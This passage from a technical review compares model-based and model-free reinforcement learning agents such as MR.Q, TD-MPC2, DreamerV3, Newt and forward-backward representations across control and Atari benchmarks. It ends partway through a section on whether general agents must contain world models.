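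Planning agents have since moved ahead again, according to their developers' own measurements. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) starts from BMPC, the TD-MPC2 variant whose policy imitates its planner, and makes three changes to how the agent uses its model.

The first is to the planner's score. TD-MPC2 adds its terminal value only at the horizon, whereas EfficientTDMPC averages the scores the plan would get if it stopped after one action, after two, and so on up to the horizon H:

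Q = (1/H) Σₕ Qₕ,

where Qₕ counts the first h planned actions and lets the value network cover the rest. A plan can no longer win because of one overrated state at its end. The second change is to roll every plan through several dynamics networks and average the results. The third applies when the agent plans again from old recordings to give its policy fresh examples to imitate. There it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, since nobody executes those plans and the environment never exposes their errors.

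EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final score in 57% fewer steps, without significantly more training time. Evers and colleagues report that it beat the previous best by more than 45% across 14 HumanoidBench tasks and 28 DeepMind Control tasks, against baselines that include the model-free SimBa-v2. That figure measures the area under the learning curve during the first half of the training budget, which gives faster learners an advantage and could overstate the difference at the end of training.

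### When simulation is cheap

A fast simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once. Developers usually train on these copies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a model-free method that updates its policy on fresh experience and then discards it. This wastes data but needs little computation. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on one graphics processor. FastTD3, a 2025 agent, also runs many copies in parallel but reuses old data. It learned a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor.

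*RN-D* (2026) introduces a PPO variant that chooses among discrete bins for each action and compares its wall-clock time with that of TD-MPC2. On a simulated humanoid, TD-MPC2 made little progress in the time that the model-free agents needed to learn. On a task where a robot arm stacks cubes, the PPO variant succeeded quickly and TD-MPC2 only much later, while TD3, another model-free agent, failed. The exact time gap means little because the PPO variant and TD3 ran on two graphics processors and TD-MPC2 on a different one, which the paper describes as typically faster. It's also unclear how much of the gap comes from the world model and how much from TD-MPC2's code, which was not written for thousands of parallel simulations.

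PPO looks far worse when a benchmark limits its steps. Fujimoto and colleagues gave it 2.5 million steps in each Atari game, and on average it scored slightly below random play. On proprioceptive control tasks, PPO averaged 254 points and DreamerV3 averaged 530. Hafner and colleagues also reported that DreamerV3 beat PPO across their benchmarks, using one fixed configuration for each algorithm. Both comparisons hold interaction steps roughly equal, which suits PPO least. They are useful to a developer who trains on a physical robot, but much less useful to one who could give PPO a hundred times more data in the same time.

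Another possibility is that DreamerV3's advantage comes from the techniques that keep its training stable, such as symlog compression and return normalisation. These don't require a world model, and *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested them in PPO. More than 10,000 hours of computation on Atari and control tasks showed no general improvement. The techniques helped a lot when PPO received raw Atari scores, but no more than the standard practice of clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. So they solve the problem of reward scale, as Hafner and colleagues intended, but don't by themselves explain DreamerV3's scores. We can't conclude from this that the world model explains those scores, because Hafner and colleagues developed the techniques around Dreamer's networks and losses.

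### How MR.Q learns

MR.Q (Model-based Representations for Q-learning) is Fujimoto and colleagues' attempt to find out whether predictions are useful without a planner or imagined trajectories. It has five parts:

- State encoder: zₛ = f(s)
- State-action encoder: zₛₐ = g(zₛ, a)
- Predictor: (ẑ′, r̂, d̂) = M zₛₐ
- Value: Q(zₛₐ)
- Policy: a = π(zₛ)

The predictor is a single matrix M that reads three things off zₛₐ, namely the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode ends. The encoders and M train together on recorded sequences of five steps. MR.Q encodes the first state, applies the recorded actions one after another, and compares each prediction with the recording:

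L = Σₜ [ ‖ẑ′ₜ − z̄′ₜ‖² + 0.1 · CE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + 0.1 · (d̂ₜ − dₜ)² ].

Here z̄′ is the latent state an older copy of the encoder computes for the next observation, and the reward loss is a cross-entropy over bins, as in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2.

MR.Q trains its value network and policy separately, and their losses don't change the encoders. The value target is the sum of three recorded rewards and the smaller of two value estimates for the state that follows. To act, MR.Q encodes the state and runs the policy once. It makes predictions only to train its encoders.

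The motivation comes from a result about linear value functions. Suppose Q is a weighted sum of features, Q = zₛₐ · w. A model-free learner finds the weights w by repeatedly correcting its estimate of the return. A model-based learner fits one linear map from the features to the reward and another from the features to the next features, then adds up the predicted rewards over all future steps. Fujimoto and colleagues, building on earlier work, prove that both arrive at the same w. An example with a single feature z shows why. Let the reward be 2z, let z halve at every step, and let the discount be 0.9. The model-based learner adds 2 + 0.9 · 0.5 · 2 + …, which gives 2/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 3.64. The model-free learner solves w = 2 + 0.45w, which gives the same number.

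Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that the error in the value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times a sum of the errors in predicting the reward and the next features. Features that make both easy to predict should therefore make the value easy to learn. The practical agent departs from this theory in several ways. Its value network is nonlinear, and the agent predicts the next state's features without the next action, so that the target doesn't shift whenever the policy changes. When they removed these departures, performance fell sharply on every benchmark. So although the theory suggested the loss, it doesn't explain why the finished agent works.

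Like TD-MPC2, MR.Q has a latent dynamics model and a reward head, so a developer could in principle search with it. But MR.Q does not currently search, so replacing the reward head alone would not change its behaviour. A developer would also have to retrain its value network and policy on relabelled recordings or new experience, because MR.Q does not generate experience with its model.

### MR.Q against DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2

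Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 tasks with one set of hyperparameters and ten random seeds. In the five Gym tasks, a simulated body runs or hops. The table gives mean scores, on a scale where TD3 scores 1 for Gym and out of 1,000 for the Control Suite. The last column gives the best of the other model-free agents they tested.

| Benchmark | MR.Q | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | Best other model-free agent |
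|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, 5 tasks | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.57 (TD7) |
| Control Suite from body readings, 28 tasks | 835 | 530 | 783 | 566 (TD7) |
| Control Suite from images, 28 tasks | 602 | 463 | 492 | 510 (DrQ-v2) |
| Atari, 57 games, 2.5 million steps | 2.54 | 3.74 | – | 1.08 (Rainbow) |

MR.Q lost to DreamerV3 on Atari by every aggregate measure, with an IQM of 0.90 against 1.46. On Gym, it lost narrowly to TD7, which was developed on that benchmark and also trains on a predictive loss.

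MR.Q's lead over TD-MPC2 on body readings comes from four tasks with the same simulated dog, where MR.Q averaged 832 and TD-MPC2 416. On the remaining 24 tasks, TD-MPC2 was slightly ahead, 844 to 836. DreamerV3 learned almost nothing on the dog and humanoid tasks, which accounts for much of its low average. On images, all the agents failed with the humanoid, and none did well with the dog.

Fujimoto and colleagues ran DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 themselves on the control tasks, using the published code and default settings. For Atari, they copied DreamerV3's scores from Hafner and colleagues. They chose MR.Q's design by testing variants on the same four benchmarks they used for the final scores, which gives it an advantage over agents run with default settings.

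Liu and colleagues partly checked these numbers by retraining MR.Q. It scored 791 points on the Control Suite with body readings, 44 fewer than its developers reported, while NASDAQ scored 805. Their figures for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on that benchmark match Fujimoto and colleagues' to the last digit, so they are not a second measurement. On Gym, Fujimoto and colleagues have TD-MPC2 ahead of DreamerV3 by 1.04 to 0.76, whereas Liu and colleagues have DreamerV3 ahead by 0.66 to 0.36. The slight difference between their scales can't explain so sharp a reversal. The cause could be a detail such as how the code handles episodes that end early when a body falls over, for which Fujimoto and colleagues had to use a separate branch of TD-MPC2's code. MR.Q is still well ahead of both agents on Gym in both papers.

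### How much the predictive loss contributes

Fujimoto and colleagues removed MR.Q's predictive losses and trained its encoder through the value function instead. The average score fell by 0.56 on Gym and by about 190 points on the Control Suite with body readings, but only by about 70 points with images. Most of the drop came from bodies that are hard to control. The dog's trotting score fell from 877 to 65, while scores for the walker and the cart with a pole hardly changed. Even without the predictive losses, MR.Q would average about 645 on the Control Suite with body readings, well above DreamerV3's 530, so something other than prediction explains a good part of its advantage over DreamerV3 there.

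Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the scale of the inputs also matters. NASDAQ predicts the next observation, whereas MR.Q predicts the next latent state. Earlier agents that predicted observations had failed on tasks such as making a simulated dog run, and Liu and colleagues traced this to input scale. If one joint reading varies 100 times as much as another, its squared error can be 10,000 times as large, and the encoder learns to represent little else. Liu and colleagues therefore rescale every reading by its recent mean and spread, leaving out episodes with unusually low returns. The next table shows what the rescaling and the predictive losses each add. All versions normalise image pixels in the ordinary way, so the first row applies only to body readings.

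| Version of NASDAQ | Gym | Control Suite, body readings | Control Suite, images | Atari 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling, no prediction | 1.29 | 593 | – | – |
| Rescaling only | 1.55 | 744 | 422 | 0.38 |
| Also predicts the next observation | 1.79 | 805 | 589 | 0.86 |
| Also predicts the next few rewards | 1.78 | 762 | 606 | 0.93 |

With body readings, rescaling added 151 points on the Control Suite and prediction added another 61. A model-free agent with no predictive loss came within 47 points of Liu and colleagues' own run of MR.Q. Prediction mattered much more with images, where it more than doubled the Atari score. Joint angles already give an agent most of the state it needs, but an agent that sees pixels has to learn the state, and the reward is a weak signal to learn it from.

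Liu and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that compared predicting latent states with predicting observations. In experiments, predicting latent states worked better on noisy or distracting tasks, and predicting observations worked better when rewards were rare. A theoretical analysis found that observation prediction generally yields better features, while latent prediction is more robust to disturbances in the input.

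Predictive losses also add little training time. Liu and colleagues timed several agents on one control task using the same GPU, after shrinking DreamerV3 to a comparable size. NASDAQ's training time was the closest to that of plain model-free agents, and it trained faster than DrQ-v2 when learning from images.

### Learning to predict or using the model?

Fujimoto and colleagues propose that model-based learning helps mainly through the representation it produces, and that planning and imagined experience may be unnecessary on common benchmarks. MR.Q's results on continuous control support this, since it matches or beats TD-MPC2 with much the same training signals and no planner.

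Three findings count against it. The first is that DreamerV3 beats both MR.Q and NASDAQ on Atari. DreamerV3's far larger network could explain that, and so could its recurrent memory, which MR.Q lacks. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that MR.Q isn't equipped for tasks that need memory or difficult exploration. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, MR.Q scored 50 and DreamerV3 scored 1,310.

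The second is EfficientTDMPC, in which Evers and colleagues improved a planning agent mainly by changing how it uses its model. Two of the three changes don't alter the predictive loss, though the extra dynamics networks do affect what the encoder learns. BMPC also plans, so the 57% saving compares better planning with worse planning. SimBa-v2 doesn't plan, but it also differs from EfficientTDMPC in many other ways.

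The third is the experiment by Hamrick and colleagues, in which full tree search during training nearly doubled MuZero's median strength. This is the cleanest evidence that using a model can matter, because it compared versions of a single agent. However, the experiment dates from 2020, and MuZero's model had no self-supervised loss. A better representation might have made search less necessary.

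Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2 performs much worse when its policy acts without the planner. The planner collected the training data, so the value network has seen few of the actions the policy prefers and estimates their value poorly. The test therefore measures the effect of removing the planner from an agent trained with it, and gives little evidence about how an agent trained without a planner from the start would perform.

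A decisive experiment would train two versions of one network with the same predictive loss. One would use the model only as a training signal, and the other would also use it for planning or imagination. Both would get the same number of steps, and the first would get extra updates or a larger network to match the computation the second uses for planning or imagination. If the second still scored higher across Atari, HumanoidBench and the Control Suite, the hypothesis would be wrong. The other half of the claim, that predicting helps, would be wrong if large, well-normalised networks such as SimBa's gained nothing from a predictive loss. They may already gain little from one when the inputs are body readings, but the evidence that prediction helps with images is strong.

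On current evidence, the hypothesis is probably right about the standard continuous-control tasks, unproven on Atari, and wrong for games like Go, where Hamrick and colleagues found that search kept helping even after training. A developer who wants the best performance on one fixed control task therefore has reason to make the agent learn to predict, but only weak reasons to keep a model that the agent can plan with. An agent like MR.Q can meet that developer's needs with its objective built into a value network and a policy.

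## When tasks are many or new, which designs adapt best?

MR.Q stores its objective in its value network and policy, which is no drawback while the task stays the same. A world model should help when tasks multiply or change, but other designs can adapt too. Some model-free agents accept a new reward without simulating the future, and any agent that keeps its recorded experience can learn a new task from it. In simple navigation tests, latent planning did better than several of these alternatives when the surroundings changed or data were scarce, and worse when good data were plentiful. On large sets of known tasks, MR.Q has matched or beaten a strong planning agent. Few of these tests use a kind of reward that is new to the agent.

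### Relabelling stored experience

The simplest alternative to a world model is to store the recorded steps themselves. When the reward changes, a developer computes the new reward for every recorded step and runs an ordinary model-free algorithm on the result. In the five-cell corridor, Q-learning failed after the reward moved because it had discarded its data. With one copy of each of the six transitions, it could have replayed them with the new rewards until its values were right, without taking any new steps in the corridor.

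Yarats and colleagues tested this approach in ExORL (2022). Exploration agents collected data without a task, the researchers added task rewards afterwards, and model-free algorithms learned from the labelled data alone. According to *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), ExORL showed that such data allow off-policy algorithms, which can learn from behaviour other than their own, to perform well without further interaction. Unlike Plan2Explore's actor, these algorithms did not train in a world model.

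Learning values directly from recorded data requires a full training run for every new reward. The learner must also extrapolate the values of actions missing from the data, just as a world model must extrapolate their effects, so poor coverage is a problem for both designs.

### Successor features

A model-free agent can avoid the repeated training by storing predictions that don't involve the reward. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, make this possible for rewards of the form

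r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w.

Here φ is a list of numbers describing a step, called features, and w is a list of weights. The dot product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. For a given policy, the agent learns the discounted sum of features it can expect from each action onwards:

ψ(s, a) = E[φₜ + γφₜ₊₁ + γ²φₜ₊₂ + …].

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value is the expected future total of each feature, combined with the same weights: q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. Suppose a robot's two features are metres covered and parcels delivered, and the expected totals after action A are 2 and 0.5. With weights of 1 and 4, the action's value is 2 · 1 + 0.5 · 4 = 4. The table adds a second action and a second reward, which has a positive weight on distance and a small negative weight on deliveries.

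| Action | Expected future features | Value with weights 1 and 4 | Value with weights 3 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| B | 1 and 1 | 5 | 2 |

The agent switches from B to A as soon as the weights change. It learns ψ much as Q-learning learns a value, but with features in place of the reward, so it needs no one-step model. A developer can write the new weights by hand or fit them to labelled examples by linear regression.

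ψ still depends on the old objective because it describes the policy learned for that objective. In the corridor, let the two features be "entered cell 1" and "entered cell 5", and let the agent's policy be to go right. From cell 3, moving right gives future features of 0 and 0.9. Moving left and then following the policy gives 0 and 0.729. When the reward moves to cell 1, the weights become 1 and 0, and both moves have a value of 0. The agent can't tell that going left twice would reach the reward, because ψ assumes it will turn round after the first step.

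Barreto and colleagues address this by storing successor features for several policies. The agent evaluates each policy with the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. If it had also stored a policy that goes left, moving left would have a value of 0.9 under that policy, and the agent would go left. If the successor features are accurate, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy, though it may not be optimal.

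The features also limit which rewards the agent can accept. No weights on "entered cell 1" and "entered cell 5" can express a reward for each visit to cell 3. The agent that stored the six transitions could plan for that reward immediately.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier proposed forward-backward representations in 2021 to remove both restrictions, the hand-picked features and the short list of policies. The agent learns two networks from recordings without rewards. The backward network B turns a state into a vector. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a vector z of the same length, which specifies a policy. Training adjusts them so that

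F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

matches the discounted number of future visits to s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy z, divided by how common s′ is in the recordings. Policy z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

When the agent receives a new reward function, it sets z to the average of r(s)B(s) over recorded states. Suppose there are three recorded states with B vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and their rewards are 3, 0 and 6. The sum is (9, 6), so z = (3, 2). If F is (1, 0.5) for one action and (0.5, 2) for another, their values, F · z, are 4 and 5.5, and the agent takes the second.

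The method works because the value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of each state's reward times the expected visits to it. If F · B gives the visits exactly, F can be moved outside the sum, leaving the average of r(s)B(s), which is z. So F · z is the true value of policy z under the new reward. Policy z takes the action with the highest such value, and a policy that always takes the best action under its own values is optimal. With an exact fit, the agent can therefore get an optimal policy for any reward by computing one average.

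In practice the fit is approximate. An exact fit generally requires vectors of 1,000 numbers in an environment with 1,000 states. Shorter vectors lose some of the differences between states, and the agent does badly on rewards that depend on those differences. The recordings also have to cover the states that matter, as they do for a world model.

Meta Motivo, released by researchers at Meta in December 2024, applies the method to whole-body control of a simulated humanoid. Its training includes an added term that keeps its policies close to recorded human movement. A user can ask it to imitate a motion, reach a pose or maximise a reward function without retraining it. In late 2025, BFM-Zero applied the approach to a physical humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

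A forward-backward agent is model-free because it never simulates a trajectory, but its objective is still a separate input that a developer can change in moments. So an agent can have a replaceable reward without simulating single steps. But a forward-backward agent doesn't keep the dynamics separate from its policies. If someone builds a wall between cells 3 and 4 of the corridor, the agent with a transition table corrects two entries, while a forward-backward agent has to relearn F for every policy whose path crossed the wall.

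The table sets these rivals beside the two main world-model designs.

| Design | Work when a new reward arrives | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling and model-free learning | Label recordings, train a new policy and value function | One training run per reward |
| Successor features | Choose or fit the weights | Reward must be a weighted sum of the features |
| Forward-backward representations | Average r(s)B(s) over recordings | Vector length limits which rewards it can tell apart |
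| Dreamer | Label recordings, fit a reward head, retrain actor and critic in imagination | One training run per reward, inside the model |
| Latent planner without a terminal value | Change the score | Short horizon and more computation per action |

### Learning from recordings without rewards

Sobal and colleagues compared a latent planner with model-free methods that learn from the same kind of data. They made 23 datasets of recordings without rewards in two navigation environments seen from above, and trained six methods on them:

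- GCBC copies recorded actions that led to a given goal.
- GCIQL learns values for reaching each goal.
- HIQL adds a second policy that proposes subgoals.
- CRL learns which states and goals belong to the same journey.
- HILP learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and a policy that can move in any direction of that space.
- PLDM, short for Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model, learns an encoder and a predictor of the next latent state. It searches for actions whose predicted latent states stay close to the goal's.

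The first four are goal-conditioned, meaning their policy takes a goal as input. HILP can also accept other tasks, so it is the method in the comparison most similar to forward-backward representations. PLDM is a goal-image planner, like DINO-WM. Its extra losses spread the latent states apart and train the network to predict the action that connects two of them, so the encoder can't map every input to the same point.

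In the Two-Rooms environment, a dot has 200 steps to reach a goal on the other side of a wall with one door. Each dataset has about 3 million steps. About 35% of the trajectories in the first dataset pass through the door, and none in the second do. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Good data | No trajectory through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
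| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |

With good data, the planner came last, and Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict gains less from skilled trajectories than a policy trained to act. The second column shows results for stitching, the ability to combine pieces of different recordings into a route that none of them contains. HILP did this perfectly and PLDM succeeded in about a third of attempts, although the paper's abstract lists stitching among the strengths of planning. PLDM beat the four goal-conditioned methods, but its lead over HIQL is small compared with HIQL's standard deviation of 13.8 points.

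Shorter recordings produced a similar split. Crossing between the farthest corners takes about 90 steps, so a dataset of 16-step episodes never contains a full crossing. The goal-conditioned methods failed on such data, while HILP and PLDM still worked. Goal-conditioned methods choose their practice goals from later in the same recording, so short recordings give them no distant goals. PLDM only has to learn what each step does, and a short recording shows that as well as a long one. The same reasoning explains why PLDM and HILP also did better on data from random movement, in which the dot moved only about 10 pixels on average.

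PLDM's advantage was clearer when data were scarce. It reached nearly 50% success with a few thousand steps, whereas HILP needed more data than the other model-free methods.

The largest difference came in the second environment, a maze with movable walls. The agents trained on 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, using data from random actions, and were tested on layouts they had never seen. On a single fixed layout, every method reached 100% success. On new layouts, PLDM succeeded reliably after training on as few as five, while the other methods failed. The other methods, including HILP, had learned policies for the training layouts, whereas PLDM had learned how the ball moves and how walls affect it, and planned its route while acting.

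Only one experiment changed the objective. In it, an agent had to stay away from a second agent that chased it for 100 steps. Flipping the sign of PLDM's planning score made it maximise distance from the chaser instead of minimising distance to a goal. For HILP, the requested direction was reversed. Neither agent was trained further. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a larger distance from the chaser. The goal-conditioned methods couldn't take part because their policies accept only destinations and can't represent the goal of avoiding a place.

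Planning made PLDM about 100 times slower to evaluate than the model-free methods. Sobal and colleagues caution that results in simple navigation may not predict results on physical robots. Their comparison also leaves out forward-backward representations and the relabelling approach, so it shows that latent planning generalises better than HILP, but not that it beats every model-free method that can take a new reward.

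### One agent for many known tasks

Another way to prepare for many tasks is to train one agent on all of them and tell it which one to do. In 2023, Hansen and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 this way on 80 tasks, 50 from Meta-World and 30 from the DeepMind Control Suite. The data were 545 million steps from the replay buffers of 240 single-task agents, so they ranged from random to expert behaviour. The agent learned a code for each task together with its other parameters. The table gives its average score out of 100 and the training time on one graphics processor.

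| Model size | Average score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 16.0 | 3.7 days |
| 5 million parameters | 49.5 | 4.2 days |
| 19 million parameters | 57.1 | 5.3 days |
| 48 million parameters | 68.0 | 12 days |
| 317 million parameters | 70.6 | 33 days |

Hansen and colleagues saw no sign of saturation and described the score as roughly linear in the logarithm of model size. The last row fits that description poorly, since 6.6 times as many parameters added only 2.6 points.

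In a plot of the learned task codes, similar tasks lay close together, but the similarity depended more on the body and objects involved than on the goal, such as walking or running. The codes therefore seem to have captured mostly the environment, with the objective as a smaller adjustment. A world model that kept dynamics and objective apart would instead need one description of each body, shared by all of that body's tasks.

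Hansen and colleagues pretrained a 19-million-parameter agent on 70 tasks, then finetuned all of it on each of ten other tasks. After 20,000 steps, which is 20 episodes in the Control Suite or 100 in Meta-World, it scored about twice as high as an agent learning from scratch. The experiment can't show which part of the agent produced this gain, because the encoder, dynamics, value and policy were all carried over together.

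Games offer less to share, because each has its own dynamics. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on all 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark. It reached a mean of 110.4% of human performance, against 114.2% for 26 separate agents using STORM, an earlier design, and it had half as many parameters. The agent groups similar games and gives each group its own image encoder, reward predictor and critic. A router selects parts of the dynamics model for each game, and an extra loss trains the hidden state to encode which game is being played. One agent can thus replace 26 with little loss of skill, but it does so largely by learning to distinguish the games.

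*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) extends TD-MPC2 into Newt, an agent that trains first on demonstrations and then online, interacting with all its tasks at once. The paper's benchmark, MMBench, contains 200 tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, walking bodies, arcade games and navigation. For each task, Newt takes an embedding of a written instruction as input. Hansen and colleagues report that Newt outperformed a set of strong baselines and adapted quickly to unseen tasks. However, they write in the notes on the released models that they don't expect the models to handle new tasks reliably without finetuning on data from those tasks.

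### MR.Q against Newt

In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues tested whether Newt's results come from planning or from what it learns by predicting. They ran MR.Q, which has a predictive auxiliary loss but no planner, on MMBench with the same written instructions.

With 10 million steps of interaction, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten domains, averaged over five seeds. It stayed ahead in selected runs of up to 50 million steps. It also scored higher in five domains when both agents saw images through the same frozen, pretrained encoder. Because it doesn't plan, it reached high scores in fewer hours. When one agent learned all 200 tasks, the setting closest to Newt's purpose, MR.Q scored 0.11 to Newt's 0.08 on a normalised scale after 2 million steps, but the two finished with similar scores.

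Both agents first trained for 10 million steps on 200 tasks, then were compared on the remaining 28, which were new to both.

| Finetuning steps on the new task | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

MR.Q finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. But neither agent could do much with a new instruction alone, as the first row shows. Both needed many steps with the new reward, and 200,000 steps is four times the 50,000 each training task would have received if the 10 million had been split equally.

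Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that representation learning, not planning, drives performance on many tasks. Some of their results support this. In a single-task experiment, adding predictive losses to PPO improved it at all four network sizes they tried, while plain PPO gained little from a larger network. MR.Q also beat a version without an encoder in three of four domains and tied with it in the other.

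The encoder-free version is TD3 with the raw body readings and the instruction as input. It learns no predictive representation, yet it matched or beat Newt in all four domains. So beating Newt at this budget is weak evidence about why predictive agents perform well. Newt may learn slowly at first because it has to fit a model, a value function and a planner's policy together.

The budget matters because earlier work on the benchmark ran for 100 million steps or more, while 10 million steps shared over 200 tasks give each task only about 100 episodes of 500 steps. A developer with physical robots would care about this range, but the main comparison doesn't test Newt at the budget its developers intended, and the longer runs get only halfway to it. Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe Newt's world model, planner and instructions but don't mention its training on demonstrations, so it's unclear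 whether their runs included it. Fujimoto, who led the development of MR.Q, co-wrote the paper, so the earlier caution about developers testing their own agents applies.

Even with these reservations, the study counters a common argument for planning agents, that sharing a world model across tasks gives them an advantage model-free agents can't match. At moderate budgets, the model-free MR.Q benefits at least as much from sharing an encoder across tasks.

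### Keeping the model and replacing the heads

Newt and MR.Q learn their tasks at the same time. In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*, Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained world-model agents on simulated robot-arm tasks one after another, using a procedure closer to reward swapping. Each agent had a backbone, which encoded observations and predicted the next latent state, and task heads for the reward, the end of the episode, the value and the policy. For each new task, they kept the backbone and started the heads from scratch. The backbone continued to train, so it was reused but not frozen.

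Each of the six task sequences ends with a task that recombines the earlier ones. In one, the arm learns to reach for points in three different planes and then anywhere in space. In another, it learns to pick up a cube, then to open a drawer, and finally to open the drawer and put the cube inside. Zhou and colleagues measured reuse by how much faster the agent learned the final task than it would have from scratch, and forgetting by how far its scores on earlier tasks fell, on a scale where a scripted expert gets 100.

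The table averages results over four training methods, from plain finetuning to methods that protect old knowledge. In each cell, the first number is reuse (higher is better) and the second is forgetting (lower is better).

| Agent | New combination of actions | New combination of objects | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 21.6 / 5.9 | 24.5 / 11.8 | 15.5 / 30.1 |
| TD-MPC2 | 16.8 / 32.2 | −1.9 / 57.8 | 1.5 / 68.7 |

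Reusing its previously trained backbone barely helped TD-MPC2 when the objects changed. Zhou and colleagues attribute DreamerV3's advantage to its decoder, which makes the latent state keep details the current task doesn't use. The Craftax exploration experiments are consistent with this explanation, since DreamerV3 also prepared better for new rewards there than decoder-free models did. But the two agents also differ in recurrent memory and planning, among other things, and Zhou and colleagues did not equalise their size or computation.

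The forgetting scores show a practical problem with storing reward heads for later use. Zhou and colleagues saved the heads for each task when it ended and later ran them unchanged on the current backbone, which by then produced different latent states. A developer who wants to switch between stored objectives therefore has to stop the world model from learning, retrain the heads whenever it changes, or find a way to add knowledge without altering the latent states the heads rely on.

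The Prismatic World Model, a relative of TD-MPC2, predicts dynamics with several small networks, called experts, and a router that weights them. In a continual-learning test, researchers added three experts for each new task and froze the old ones. With an encoder pretrained on demonstrations of every task and then frozen, forgetting was 3.9, compared with 35.0 for TD-MPC2 with the same encoder. Reuse was about the same, at 36.2 for the modular agent and 38.1 for TD-MPC2. Without that encoder, the modular agent did no better than TD-MPC2, so the improvement depends on having data from all the tasks beforehand, which continual learning is supposed to avoid.

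Modularity did make reuse visible. On a sequence where the arm moves cubes between coloured bins, the mixture performed almost as well without the three experts added for the final task. New experts alone did poorly in every sequence tested. The agent evidently carried over its knowledge of the dynamics, but the benchmark includes no model-free agent, so it's unclear whether a world model reuses more than an agent like MR.Q would.

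### Known tasks and arbitrary rewards

A task code selects one of the objectives the agent practised, whereas accepting an arbitrary reward means acting on a function that nobody had written during training. An agent can excel at the first and be unable to do the second. The next table shows what was new at test time in the experiments above and how the agent found out what to do.

| Experiment | New at test time | Source of the objective |
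|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 on 80 tasks | Nothing | Learned task code |
| Newt and MR.Q on MMBench | Nothing | Written instruction |
| TD-MPC2 on 10 held-out tasks | Task | 20,000 steps with the new reward |
| Newt and MR.Q on 28 held-out tasks | Task | Instruction, then up to 200,000 steps with the new reward |
| Robot-arm sequences | Combination of familiar tasks | New heads trained on the new reward |
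| PLDM in unseen mazes | Layout | Picture of the goal |
| PLDM and HILP in the chase | Objective | Reversed score or direction |

The last row is the only one in which an agent received a different kind of objective and acted on it without further training, and that objective was the old one with its sign reversed. The robot-arm sequences and the held-out tasks involve new rewards, but the agent also collects new experience with them, so a high score could come from a good world model, an encoder that helps any learner, or a policy already trained to move. Plan2Explore's transfer test with the cheetah remains a more direct comparison because the agent received new reward formulas after exploration had ended, though the test included no model-free agent that could accept them.

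Researchers could run a better test with existing materials. *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints* (Hansen and Wang) provides a video world model trained on 427 hours of recordings from 210 tasks, following the recipe of Dreamer 4. Each version includes a tokenizer and a dynamics model, but users must supply the reward head and the actor. Researchers could write a few dozen new reward functions for the same bodies and scenes, and give each to an agent trained inside this model, a forward-backward agent and a model-free agent that relearns from relabelled recordings. All three would use the same recordings and no new interaction, and researchers would measure the computation each needed per reward. If the model-free agent matched the agent trained in the world model, a separate world model would have an advantage only when the dynamics changed, which is where PLDM's lead was largest.

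Multitask benchmarks give developers little reason to make the objective replaceable. An agent that takes an instruction as input and uses one value network for every objective can score as well as one that plans, even though the first agent is limited to a fixed set of objectives.

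## Must a capable general agent contain a world model and a separate objective?

Some researchers expect that more general agents will need a world model, and a few also expect the objective to be a separate part. A 2025 theorem supports a limited version of the claim about world models. It can't support the claim about objectives, because it assumes that the agent receives its goal as an input.

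Pressure to make an agent more capable affects both how developers design it and what it learns in training, and the structure it learns can differ from the one they designed. TD-MPC2's code has a separate reward head, but the reward also trains its encoder. Conversely, a network built as a single block could learn to predict the effects of its actions.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

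Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can watch an agent respond to enough different goals can work out how its environment behaves. The agent's policy must therefore contain that information. The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
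- A goal is a set of states to reach at once, on the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, and a goal can offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- The agent observes the full state, and its policy returns one definite action for each combination of history and goal.
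- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

None of these assumptions concerns the agent's architecture or training, so the result applies to model-free agents too.

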